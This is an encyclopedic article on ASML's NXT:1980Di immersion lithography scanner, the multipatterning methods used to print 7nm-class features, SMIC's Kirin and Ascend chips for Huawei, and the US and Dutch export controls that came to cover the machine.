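# The ASML NXT:1980Di scanner and SMIC's 7nm chips for Huawei

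## The NXT:1980Di and how it prints 7nm-class features (2015–2020)

The TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di is a lithography scanner, a machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML shipped the first one in September 2015 and sold the model widely, including to chip factories in China. ASML designed it for the "7nm class", a generation of chips that reached phones in 2018. The wavelength of the machine's light is too long to print the smallest parts of such a chip directly, so factories have to use indirect methods.

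The model is politically important because of two Chinese companies. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other firms design. Huawei makes phones and telecommunications equipment and designs its own processors, the Kirin series for phones and the Ascend series for artificial intelligence. Until 2020, Huawei's best chips came from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that leads the industry. Analysts believe that SMIC has since made 7nm-class processors for Huawei on ASML machines of this kind.

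ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a scanner as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The machine prints one small field, shifts the wafer and prints the next. A developer fluid then washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. A chip may have sixty layers, and each must line up accurately with the one below.

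The deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners that print the finest features use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) from an argon fluoride laser. A "dry" scanner has air between the lens and the wafer. An immersion scanner has a film of water there instead, which lets the lens work with light at steeper angles. The numerical aperture measures this light-gathering ability, and is 0.93 for a dry argon fluoride scanner and 1.35 for an immersion one, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* points out that at high speed, bubbles form in the water and droplets trail behind on the wafer, spoiling the alignment.

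Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. They produce it by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin, which turns the tin into a glowing plasma. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* gives 2026 prices of close to $90 million for an immersion scanner and more than $200 million for an EUV scanner.

### The machine and its later versions

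The NXT:1980Di is an immersion scanner whose lens has a numerical aperture of 1.35. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives its resolution as 38 nm, measured as half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. This applies to dipole illumination, in which light reaches the mask from two opposite directions and favours lines that all run the same way. The limit is 40 nm with four-way illumination, which suits lines running in two perpendicular directions. The scanner has two wafer stages, so it can measure one wafer while exposing another.

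At launch, ASML (2015) put the NXT:1980Di's speed at 275 wafers per hour, 10% more than before. ASML engineers de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) linked the extra speed to chipmakers putting each wafer through more immersion exposures, which made the cost of each pass matter more. The title of their conference paper, *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, also shows that ASML built the machine for those nodes.

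| Version | Wafers per hour | Overlay specification | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di (2015) | 275 | 1.6 nm dedicated-chuck, 2.5 nm matched-machine | New grid calibration, better alignment sensor, temperature control for the mask |
| NXT:1980Fi | 330 | 2.5 nm matched-machine | Faster stages, new immersion hood, better control of heating in the optics |
| NXT:2000i (2018) | 275 | 1.4 nm dedicated-chuck | New alignment and level sensors, closer matching to EUV scanners |
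| NXT:2050i (shipping by early 2021) | 295 | 1.0 nm dedicated-chuck | Stiffer wafer stage, new immersion hood, improved lens, more alignment measurements |

Overlay is the error in placing one printed pattern on top of another. All four versions have the same 38 nm resolution, so they can print equally fine lines. Newer models place those lines more accurately, print more wafers per hour, or both. The 1980Fi is the fastest in the table, yet ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* recommends it for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers.

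Accuracy improved through many small changes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* lists new sensors and a flatter, more durable wafer table. For the 2050i, Raaijmakers (2021) reported that engineers had raised the number of alignment marks the scanner measures on each wafer from 28 to 55. They had also traced an error of 0.5 to 1 nm to the pellicle, a thin protective film over the mask that bends in the air as the mask accelerates. Software now predicts the bending and corrects for most of it.

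An installed scanner's model name only roughly indicates what it can do. Owners of the preceding model, the NXT:1970Ci, could upgrade it on site to the performance of a 1980Di, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises upgrade packages that bring any NXT machine to the latest technology.

### The limit of a single exposure

The finest repeating pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

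half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The factor k1 depends on the illumination, the mask, the resist and the skill of the process engineers. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a repeating pattern, a physical limit that ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* also gives. Factories work a little above it. With k1 at 0.27, the 1980Di's half-pitch is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 38.6 nm, and the pitch is about 77 nm. Even at the physical limit, the pitch would be 71.5 nm. An EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33 reaches a pitch of about 33 nm even with a much easier k1 of 0.4.

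Nothing on a 7nm chip measures 7 nm. The name is purely commercial, as WikiChip notes, and the pitches tell more. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* published those of TSMC's first 7nm process. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, stand 30 nm apart. The gates that switch them have a pitch of 57 nm. The five lowest layers of metal wiring have a pitch of 40 nm, and the next five 76 nm. (TSMC had quoted slightly tighter numbers at a conference; these are the ones in its actual circuit cells.)

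A single immersion exposure can just print the 76 nm wiring, which is almost exactly at the 77 nm limit the formula predicts. The fins, the gates and the lower wiring are too fine for one exposure. Halving 77 nm gives about 38.5 nm, and TSMC stopped its wiring at 40 nm so that one halving would be enough, though the fins needed two.

### How a factory divides the pitch

Litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE, is the most direct way to halve a pitch. Designers split one dense layer between two masks, each holding every other line. For a final pitch of 40 nm, each mask has a pitch of 80 nm, which the scanner can print. The factory exposes the first mask and etches its lines into a hard layer under the resist. It then coats the wafer again, exposes the second mask with its lines halfway between the first set, and etches a second time. Together, the two masks reproduce the original layout, including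 bends and corners. Adding a third exposure and etch makes the process LELELE. The weakness of the method is that the gap between neighbouring lines depends on how accurately the scanner aligns separate exposures.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that dependence by letting a deposited film set the spacing. Suppose again that the target is 40 nm:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and etching turns them into temporary ridges, called mandrels, 20 nm wide.
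2. A deposition machine coats everything with a film 20 nm thick.
3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the sides of the mandrels. These remnants are the spacers.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel was, and the pitch is 40 nm.

The spacers can serve as the pattern for the fins themselves. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One* (Abercrombie, 2015) describes a variant for wiring, in which the spacers mark the insulating gaps and metal fills the trenches between them. Both methods produce closed loops and long parallel lines, more than the circuit needs, so a second mask is used to eliminate the excess. In the wiring variant, a block mask covers the places where no trench should be; a cut mask trims the ends of lines. The first mask looks little like the finished circuit. In Abercrombie's example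 of two short wires, it carries one of the wires, lengthened at both ends, plus an extra line whose only purpose is to support a spacer on the far side of the other wire.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer technique. Intel used it for the fins of its 10nm process, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* gives the pitch at each stage. The scanner prints lines at a relaxed pitch of 136 nm. The first set of spacers halves that to 68 nm, and an etch copies the pattern into a second temporary layer. Spacers on the sides of those new ridges halve it again to 34 nm. SAQP needs three more etches and one more deposition than SADP, but no further exposure. Starting from the tightest pitch the scanner can print, two halvings would give about 19 nm. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), the analyst Scotten Jones put the practical minimum at 20 nm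 and warned that a chip at that pitch would need many cut masks.

SemiAnalysis describes SAQP as four layers of lithography that all have to line up. That is a mistake. In one version of the process that Semiconductor Digest itemised, a single immersion exposure creates the lines, and two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches do the rest. The further exposures come from the cuts, and these can outnumber the exposure that made the lines. For the tightest wiring of the following generation, 5nm, imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* set out an immersion option with SAQP for the lines and three separate block masks. The alternative was one EUV exposure. (imec is a Belgian research centre.)

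Spacers also restrict what a designer can draw, because they favour straight lines running in one direction. Van den Brink (2014), then ASML's technology chief, estimated in his slides *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* that a 10nm chip drawn entirely in straight lines would be 15% larger than one with free shapes.

### Why overlay matters, and the two figures for it

In a LELE layer with a final pitch of 40 nm, made of 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps, a second exposure that lands 2.5 nm to one side moves each of its lines closer to one neighbour and away from the other. This leaves gaps of 17.5 nm and 22.5 nm. Wires separated by the narrower gap interfere with each other more and are more likely to short. The same error would matter half as much on a layer with a pitch of 80 nm.

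Self-alignment removes this error from the spacing of the lines but introduces another. If the factory etches the spacers too thin, neighbouring wires come out with different widths. The scanner also still has to place the cuts accurately. To cut one line in a 40 nm pattern without damaging the next, the edge of the cut has to fall inside a 20 nm gap. If the designer aims for the middle of the gap, all sources of error combined can shift the edge by at most 10 nm in either direction. Connections between layers need accurate placement too. ASML's Bart Paarhuis told Raaijmakers that a misplaced layer has less contact area with the one below, which raises the resistance and makes the chip slower and use more power.

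ASML specifies overlay in two ways. For dedicated-chuck overlay, the wafer returns to the same stage of the same scanner for its second layer, so that stage's errors affect both layers alike and largely cancel out. In the test Raaijmakers described, the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in a field and then a second layer in the same way, and the distance between the two sets is measured. Matched-machine overlay applies when different scanners print the two layers, and ASML measures it against a reference wafer. This number is larger because the errors no longer cancel, and it is the one that applies to a busy factory that sends each wafer to whichever scanner is free.

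The 1980Di's product specification is 1.6 nm or better for dedicated-chuck overlay and 2.5 nm or better for matched-machine overlay. ASML's 2015 announcement gave lower figures for both. It said the machine was "demonstrating" a dedicated-chuck overlay of 1.2 nm, most likely a good test result, and put matched-machine overlay at about 2 nm. ASML's later practice fits this reading, since it specified 1.0 nm for the 2050i and showed "champion" wafers at 0.7 to 0.8 nm. Export regulators later placed the 1980Di above a 1.5 nm threshold, which is consistent with its specification. The specified overlay is a maximum, however, so a particular 1980Di may well do better than 1.5 nm in use.

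Both figures exclude the errors that arise in production, when heat, etching and deposited films warp the wafer between exposures. Van den Brink's slides gave a target of under 3.5 nm for the 1980Di's on-product overlay, which includes those errors.

### Exposures, time and yield

The best-known count of the immersion exposures a 7nm-class wafer needs comes from the same 2014 slides. Van den Brink estimated that a 7nm chip would take 34 lithography steps if made entirely with immersion scanners, compared with 9 with EUV. Factories would have to check overlay 59 to 65 times instead of 12. He counted 6 steps for the 28nm generation, but a whole 28nm chip takes many more masks than that, so the figures must refer only to the most demanding layers.

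ASML made this forecast when it wanted to sell EUV scanners and no one yet had a 7nm process in production. Some of its claims from that year look too pessimistic. Van den Brink also said that certain 7nm layers would take as many as 13 passes, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, but nothing in TSMC's published design rules suggests a layer like that. A total of 34 is still believable. TSMC's fins, gates and five lowest wiring layers each need at least one exposure for the lines and one for the cuts, which makes 14. The five wiring layers at 76 nm, at one exposure each, bring the total to 19, not counting contacts, vertical connections or additional cuts.

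A scanner rated at 275 wafers per hour, running without stopping, can complete the equivalent of about eight wafers an hour if each needs 34 exposures, or about 46 if each needs six. Each extra exposure also adds coating, developing, etching and inspection, so a wafer spends longer in the factory and has more chances to pick up a defect.

The effect on cost is less clear. For a 10nm wiring layer, van den Brink estimated that four immersion exposures would cost about 170% as much as one EUV exposure and still not reproduce the pattern well enough. He estimated that redrawing the layer in straight lines over two or three layers would cost more than 250% as much. Jones, who does not sell scanners, expected little cost saving from EUV at first. In a January 2018 talk covered in One River's *EUV, 7-nm Roadmaps Detailed*, he predicted that its main benefit would be a "tremendous reduction" in production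 time and placement errors. His view is probably the better guide to those years, since early EUV machines were expensive and stood idle about a quarter of the time.

TSMC showed that immersion lithography could produce 7nm chips. It began mass production on its first 7nm process in April 2018 without EUV, and the early chips included Apple's A12 and Huawei's Kirin 980. TSMC says the process set company records for how quickly defects fell and output rose, so yield does not seem to have suffered much.

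Intel had much more trouble with the same kind of light. Its 10nm process roughly matched TSMC's 7nm, with about 10% more transistors in a given area by WikiChip Fuse's estimate, and Intel later sold an improved version as Intel 7. In April 2018, Intel delayed mass production to 2019. Some features needed four, five or six exposures, according to AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. Chief executive Brian Krzanich blamed the lack of EUV and "the amount of multi-patterning and the effects of that on defects", in remarks that DV Hardware reproduced.

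Intel's tightest wiring had a pitch of 36 nm and TSMC's 40 nm. Halving the smallest pitch an immersion scanner can print gives about 38 nm, so a single halving was enough for TSMC's wiring but not for Intel's. Semiconductor Digest (2017) observed when Intel revealed the number that below 40 nm a chipmaker has to use SAQP or three rounds of LELE on the wiring too. The comparison suggests that the difficulty of making 7nm-class chips without EUV depends heavily on a few nanometres of pitch, though patterning may not explain all of Intel's trouble, since Intel was also switching some of its wiring to cobalt.

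In the second quarter of 2019, TSMC started production of N7+, a variant of its 7nm process that used EUV for four critical layers. Its 6nm process then replaced more immersion layers with EUV. A chipmaker that could not buy EUV machines could still use the all-immersion method of 2018.

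## SMIC's chips for Huawei and the evidence about the machines used (2020–2026)

Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's N7+ process and, with Apple, one of the first for TSMC's 5nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study from SemiAnalysis' own chip laboratory. TSMC stopped making Huawei's 7nm chips in September 2020 in response to US sanctions. Huawei had stockpiled chips but reportedly ran out of 7nm ones in the third quarter of 2022, according to *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023, it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering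 Wheel*.

SMIC was the most advanced manufacturer still available to Huawei. It had offered a 14nm process since 2019 and called its next processes N+1 and N+2. SMIC's first known 7nm-class product was a bitcoin-mining chip sold by MinerVa. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and measures them, reported this in 2022 in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. MinerVa said the chip had been in production since July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022).

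It was an easy chip to start with because it measured only 19.3 mm², so a defect would ruin little silicon, and because it lacked the dense memory that a phone processor needs. PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs* quotes TechInsights' view, based on its first images, that the process was a "close copy" of TSMC's. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Abt answered questions about the discovery for TechInsights and said he expected SMIC's output to be very limited.

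### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights took the phone apart and found a new Huawei processor, the Kirin 9000S. Its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, measured 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5nm process.

TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. The smallest features it measured were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than those of any 5nm process TechInsights had examined. The spacing of the gates, the fins and the lowest wiring indicated a 7nm process. The chip also contained dense memory and the other parts of a full phone processor, which TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes as a first for a Chinese manufacturer at this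 level without EUV. TechInsights concluded that the chip was made with N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7nm process.

STEEL Team and colleagues later measured N+2's successor and gave the percentage change from N+2 for most dimensions. Calculating back from those changes gives N+2 a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a pitch of 40 to 44 nm in its four lowest wiring layers. None of the wiring has a pitch below 40 nm, so SMIC could make it by halving an immersion scanner's pitch once, as TSMC had done in 2018.

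The chip embarrassed Washington because US rules were explicitly meant to prevent it. Since December 2020 they had tried to keep SMIC from going below 10nm, and the October 2022 rules aimed to push Chinese chipmaking back to before 14nm. Lithography specialists had less reason to be surprised. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, written for TechInsights, James pointed out that the need for EUV at 7nm was an assumption made by the media and politicians. CSIS added that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the development came before the 2022 rules.

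### Yield and volume

After the launch, sceptics questioned whether SMIC could make the chips in large numbers. Raimondo said on 19 September 2023 that there was "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2024 that "the yield is going to kill you" and predicted that SMIC would not reach a commercially meaningful volume without EUV.

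Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and nobody outside SMIC and Huawei seems to have had a firm figure. One CSIS paper from September 2023 said SMIC's yield could be as low as 15%. Industry sources told CSIS for its other paper that it was roughly 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called a rumoured 10% "nonsense" and reported another rumour, that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre.

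These claims imply very different defect densities. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without a defect is roughly e^(−area × defect density). For a die of 1.07 cm², a density of 0.14 defects per cm² gives a yield of 86%. A yield of 50% would need a density of about 0.65, more than four times as high. Patel and colleagues conceded that hearsay was not enough and offered two pieces of indirect evidence: the transistors looked clean and uniform in TechInsights' images, and performance varied little from phone to phone. They also admitted that they did not know how many defect-free chips failed because they were too slow or used too much power. The 50% figure is probably safer for 2023.

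Even that was enough for a large phone business. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. CSIS had assumed 550 Kirin chips per wafer. With a 50% yield, 100 million chips would then take about 364,000 wafers, or about 10,000 a month over three years. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because later Kirin chips are larger. An industry source told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC was devoting about a third of a monthly capacity of 35,000 wafers to 7nm, which fits this estimate. Wennink's prediction about volume was wrong, though he may well have been right that the chips would be expensive.

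### Which machines SMIC used

A teardown cannot identify which scanner was used to make a chip, because the NXT:1980Di and its successors all have the same resolution, and the factory strips off the resist they exposed long before the chip is finished. Abt wrote that TechInsights' analysis reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but that there is no way to identify the tools that made them. A teardown can still show how SMIC built each layer, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents the patterning method layer by layer for a later chip. TechInsights titled a follow-up on the bitcoin chip *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment & technologies*, but measurements of a chip cannot confirm that, and later reporting contradicts it.

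In October 2023, unnamed people told Bloomberg that SMIC had used ASML's immersion machines and other companies' tools to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor. ASML declined to comment. The extracts in Slashdot's *Huawei's Profit Doubles With Made-in-China Chip Breakthrough* do not specify the model. In March 2024, Bloomberg's *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024), again citing unnamed people, reported that SMIC had also used equipment from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Some of the sources said that SMIC had obtained this equipment before the US banned such sales in October 2022. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond, and Applied Materials declined to comment.

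The general claim is easy to believe even though its sources are anonymous. SMIC had no EUV scanners, and China's leading maker of lithography machines was several generations behind ASML. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese suppliers could provide less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm factory needs.

The case for the NXT:1980Di in particular is weaker. Patel and colleagues argued in 2023 that the NXT:1980i family was good enough for 7nm, since TSMC had used it for its own 7nm process. They had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced ASML immersion scanners and had ordered the 1980Fi. They estimated the output of SMIC's first 7nm factory by assuming 15 scanners running day and night, each exposing 165 wafers an hour, with 60 exposures per wafer. That gives about 30,000 wafers a month. They chose the NXT:1980Di for this calculation as a deliberately cautious assumption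 about what SMIC owned, and they cite no evidence that SMIC made the Kirin on it.

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that export controls had left many Chinese factories relying on older equipment, "notably the Twinscan NXT:1980i system", to make 7nm chips, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), which covers the same report, lists SMIC and Huawei among the companies running 7nm lines on older ASML tools. This is good evidence that Chinese companies use the NXT:1980i family for 7nm production, but it does not single out the 1980Di, and it concerns factories in 2025, two years after the Kirin 9000S appeared.

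None of these sources identifies the NXT:1980Di as the machine SMIC used to make the Kirin 9000S. People infer its use from what the scanner can do and what SMIC was able to buy.

SMIC may also have used scanners newer than the 1980Di. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions* referred in 2023 to "SMIC's Twinscan NXT:2000i" scanners without giving a source. In *Chinese semiconductor industry*, on a defence forum, tphuang guessed that SMIC's 14nm factory mostly used the 2000i and its 7nm factory only the 2050i. The Financial Times reported that China's newest lines run the 2050i and 2100i, but Fudzilla's account of the report does not say whose lines they are. SMIC probably owned some of these later models, because ASML could sell them to China until the Dutch controls took effect in September 2023. A factory with both older and newer scanners would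 naturally use the newer, more accurate ones for its most demanding layers.

A scanner's model name may also indicate less about its capabilities than it used to. People familiar with the work told the Financial Times that Chinese factories had fitted older scanners with better wafer stages, lenses and sensors bought second-hand. It was unclear whether SMIC and Huawei had both obtained all of these parts.

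Bloomberg wrote that there was no suggestion that ASML's sales had broken export restrictions. The South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reported that the US rule covering the NXT:1980Di came only in October 2023. The phone was already on sale by then. But Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of telling other equipment makers that their tools were for 28nm chips and then using them for 7nm. One industry source told CSIS that the diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. CSIS found no proof either way.

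### Who made the Ascend chips

The Ascend processors sold up to 2025 are often cited, mostly mistakenly, as further proof of what SMIC can do with immersion scanners. The Ascend 910C combines two of the main dies used in the earlier 910B, and many of those dies came from TSMC.

Huawei got around the ban on dealing with TSMC by buying about $500 million worth of its 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to an analysis that appears to be by SemiAnalysis, reposted by tonyget in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. According to the same analysis, the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C chips, and every one contained TSMC dies. Government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The two figures are compatible. At $10,000 a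 wafer, the price CSIS gives for TSMC's 7nm, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies of this size. A yield of about half would then give 2 million good dies.

Examiners can tell the two manufacturers' dies apart even though SMIC's process resembles TSMC's. Standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble a chip, are 252 nm tall on SMIC's N+2 and 240 nm tall in the dense version of TSMC's 6nm process, which kept the pitches of its 7nm process. The gates are about 63 nm apart on N+2 and 57 nm apart in those TSMC cells. TechInsights probably relied on dimensions like these and on identifying features on the die, as it had with the Kirin.

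SMIC also made some 910B dies, but how many is unclear. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole* estimated the output at tens of thousands of wafers on N+2 and N+3 and described Huawei as relying primarily on SMIC. This is hard to reconcile with a set of teardowns that found only TSMC dies. The teardowns are the better evidence, although the chips examined may not have been representative.

Estimates of total output also differ widely. Those below come from a forecast by the bank Mizuho, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025); SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*; and a Bloomberg report citing unnamed people, carried by The Japan Times and in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

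| Quantity | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascend chips, 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis, 2025 |
| All Ascend chips, 2025 | 700,000 | Mizuho, May 2025 |
| All Ascend chips, 2025 | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | SemiAnalysis, 2025 |
| 910C chips, 2025 | about 300,000 | Bloomberg, September 2025 |
| 910C chips, 2026 (planned) | about 600,000 | Bloomberg, September 2025 |
| All Ascend dies, 2025 | up to 1 million | Bloomberg, September 2025 |
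| All Ascend dies, 2026 (planned) | up to 1.6 million | Bloomberg, September 2025 |

SemiAnalysis' count for 2024 and 2025 equals about 2 million dies, if each 910C contains two and every other chip contains one. The TSMC stock alone could have supplied nearly all of them, even allowing for some loss in packaging, the step that joins the dies. (CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.) Ascend sales up to the end of 2025 are therefore very weak evidence of how much SMIC produced.

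The Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, is a better test. Epoch AI, a research group, expects it to depend much more on SMIC. Huawei gave it two dies of about 400 mm² each, where the 910C has two of about 665 mm², and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. The same formula as before shows how much size matters:

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.65 defects per cm² |
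|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | 107 mm² | 86% | 50% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 57% | 7% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 39% | 1% |

The formula underestimates the yield of AI chips, because a manufacturer can switch off a few faulty cores and still sell the chip. Even so, a process that is adequate for phone chips can be nearly useless for large dies. Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at around 30% in May 2025. For a 665 mm² die, this would mean about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, which would give a healthy yield on phone chips. But Mizuho treated the 910C as an SMIC product, and so many TSMC dies were in circulation that it is uncertain what the 30% measures.

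Supply was still short in September 2026. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that it could not meet demand. SMIC may no longer be the only Chinese source. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, has reportedly started 7nm production with Huawei's involvement (Heise, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to.

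### The Kirin 9030 and N+3

Forecasters in 2023 disagreed about whether SMIC could make chips smaller than 7nm without EUV. CSIS expected "a hard stop" at 7nm. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president who had championed immersion lithography there, thought SMIC could reach 5nm with the ASML machines it already had. Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, in 2025 or 2026.

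The process used to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, falls between these forecasts. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a new process, N+3, and classed it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm process, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. STEEL Team and colleagues measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, 5% more than TSMC's 6nm process, which uses EUV. They estimate that a possible N+4 process could reach 137.8 million, about the level of TSMC's 5nm process and a density that N+3 falls roughly 18% short of.

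The two laboratories disagree about where the gain came from. TechInsights saw little improvement in the spacing of fins and gates, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the gate pitch and cell height had each shrunk by 9.5%, to 57 nm and 228 nm respectively. They also found gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves space.

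The biggest change was in the lowest wiring layer, where the pitch fell from about 40 nm to 32.5 nm. That is too fine for double patterning, which halves the printed pitch, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are just coarse enough for double patterning. The fins also need quadruple patterning, starting from printed lines 128 nm apart.

Tighter wiring also leaves less room for misplaced cuts, about 8 nm in either direction instead of 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch. The NXT:1980Di's matched-machine overlay error of up to 2.5 nm therefore takes up more of that margin. Patel and colleagues had judged the 1980i family accurate enough even for 5nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, SMIC made N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. The article does not name a scanner.

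There is no reliable figure for N+3's yield. TechInsights' analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges", mainly because of the tight wiring. The cross-sections from STEEL Team and colleagues show some of this difficulty. The finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making a 5nm chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60% and the cost of the whole process by about 20%, not counting the extra defective chips.

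Huawei evidently finds N+3's yields acceptable for a phone chip. The Kirin 9030's die is about 140 mm², and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts it as a production-quality chip. For the much larger dies of data-centre AI chips, TechInsights expects yields to be too low for the process to be viable.

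## How US and Dutch export controls reached the machine (2019–2024)

Until November 2023, no US or Dutch rule stopped ASML from shipping an NXT:1980Di from the Netherlands to a Chinese chip factory, even one that made 7nm chips. A US rule then restricted sales only if the factory made advanced chips. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence for every 1980Di it sends to China. The table shows how these changes affected an SMIC factory that makes 7nm chips and an ordinary factory that makes 28nm chips.

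| In force from | Control | 1980Di for the SMIC factory | 1980Di for the 28nm factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch block on EUV scanners | Available | Available |
| December 2020 | US Entity List entry for SMIC | Available from the Netherlands | Available |
| October 2022 | US rules on advanced chip factories | Available, if no Americans took part | Available |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch licence for overlay up to 1.50 nm | Available | Available |
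| 17 November 2023 | US licence for overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm | US licence, normally refused | Available |
| 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence for the same range | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| 31 December 2024 | US rules on foreign-made equipment | Dutch licence, and in some cases a US one | Dutch licence |

### EUV scanners and the first US rules

The controls started with EUV. Exporting countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and one entry covers scanners with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. That includes EUV scanners, whose wavelength is far shorter, but not immersion scanners such as the NXT:1980Di, which use exactly 193 nm. The Dutch government could therefore block EUV exports without a new law. A news report that Chen posted on the SemiWiki forum dates the restrictions to 2018. In 2019, the government let ASML's licence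 to deliver an EUV scanner to SMIC lapse.

In December 2020, the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export law. The department normally refused licences for equipment specific to chips of 10nm and below. Under the de minimis rule, however, a machine built in the Netherlands comes under US law only if its US-made content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for exports to China. The 1980Di's US-made content was evidently below that threshold, because Washington later had to cut the threshold to zero to cover the machine. SMIC could therefore keep buying 1980Dis from the Netherlands.

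On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules that applied to advanced chipmaking throughout China. It summarised them a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rules required suppliers to get a licence before sending anything covered by US law to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. BIS also created a new list of controlled equipment, which covered machines for depositing thin films but not scanners.

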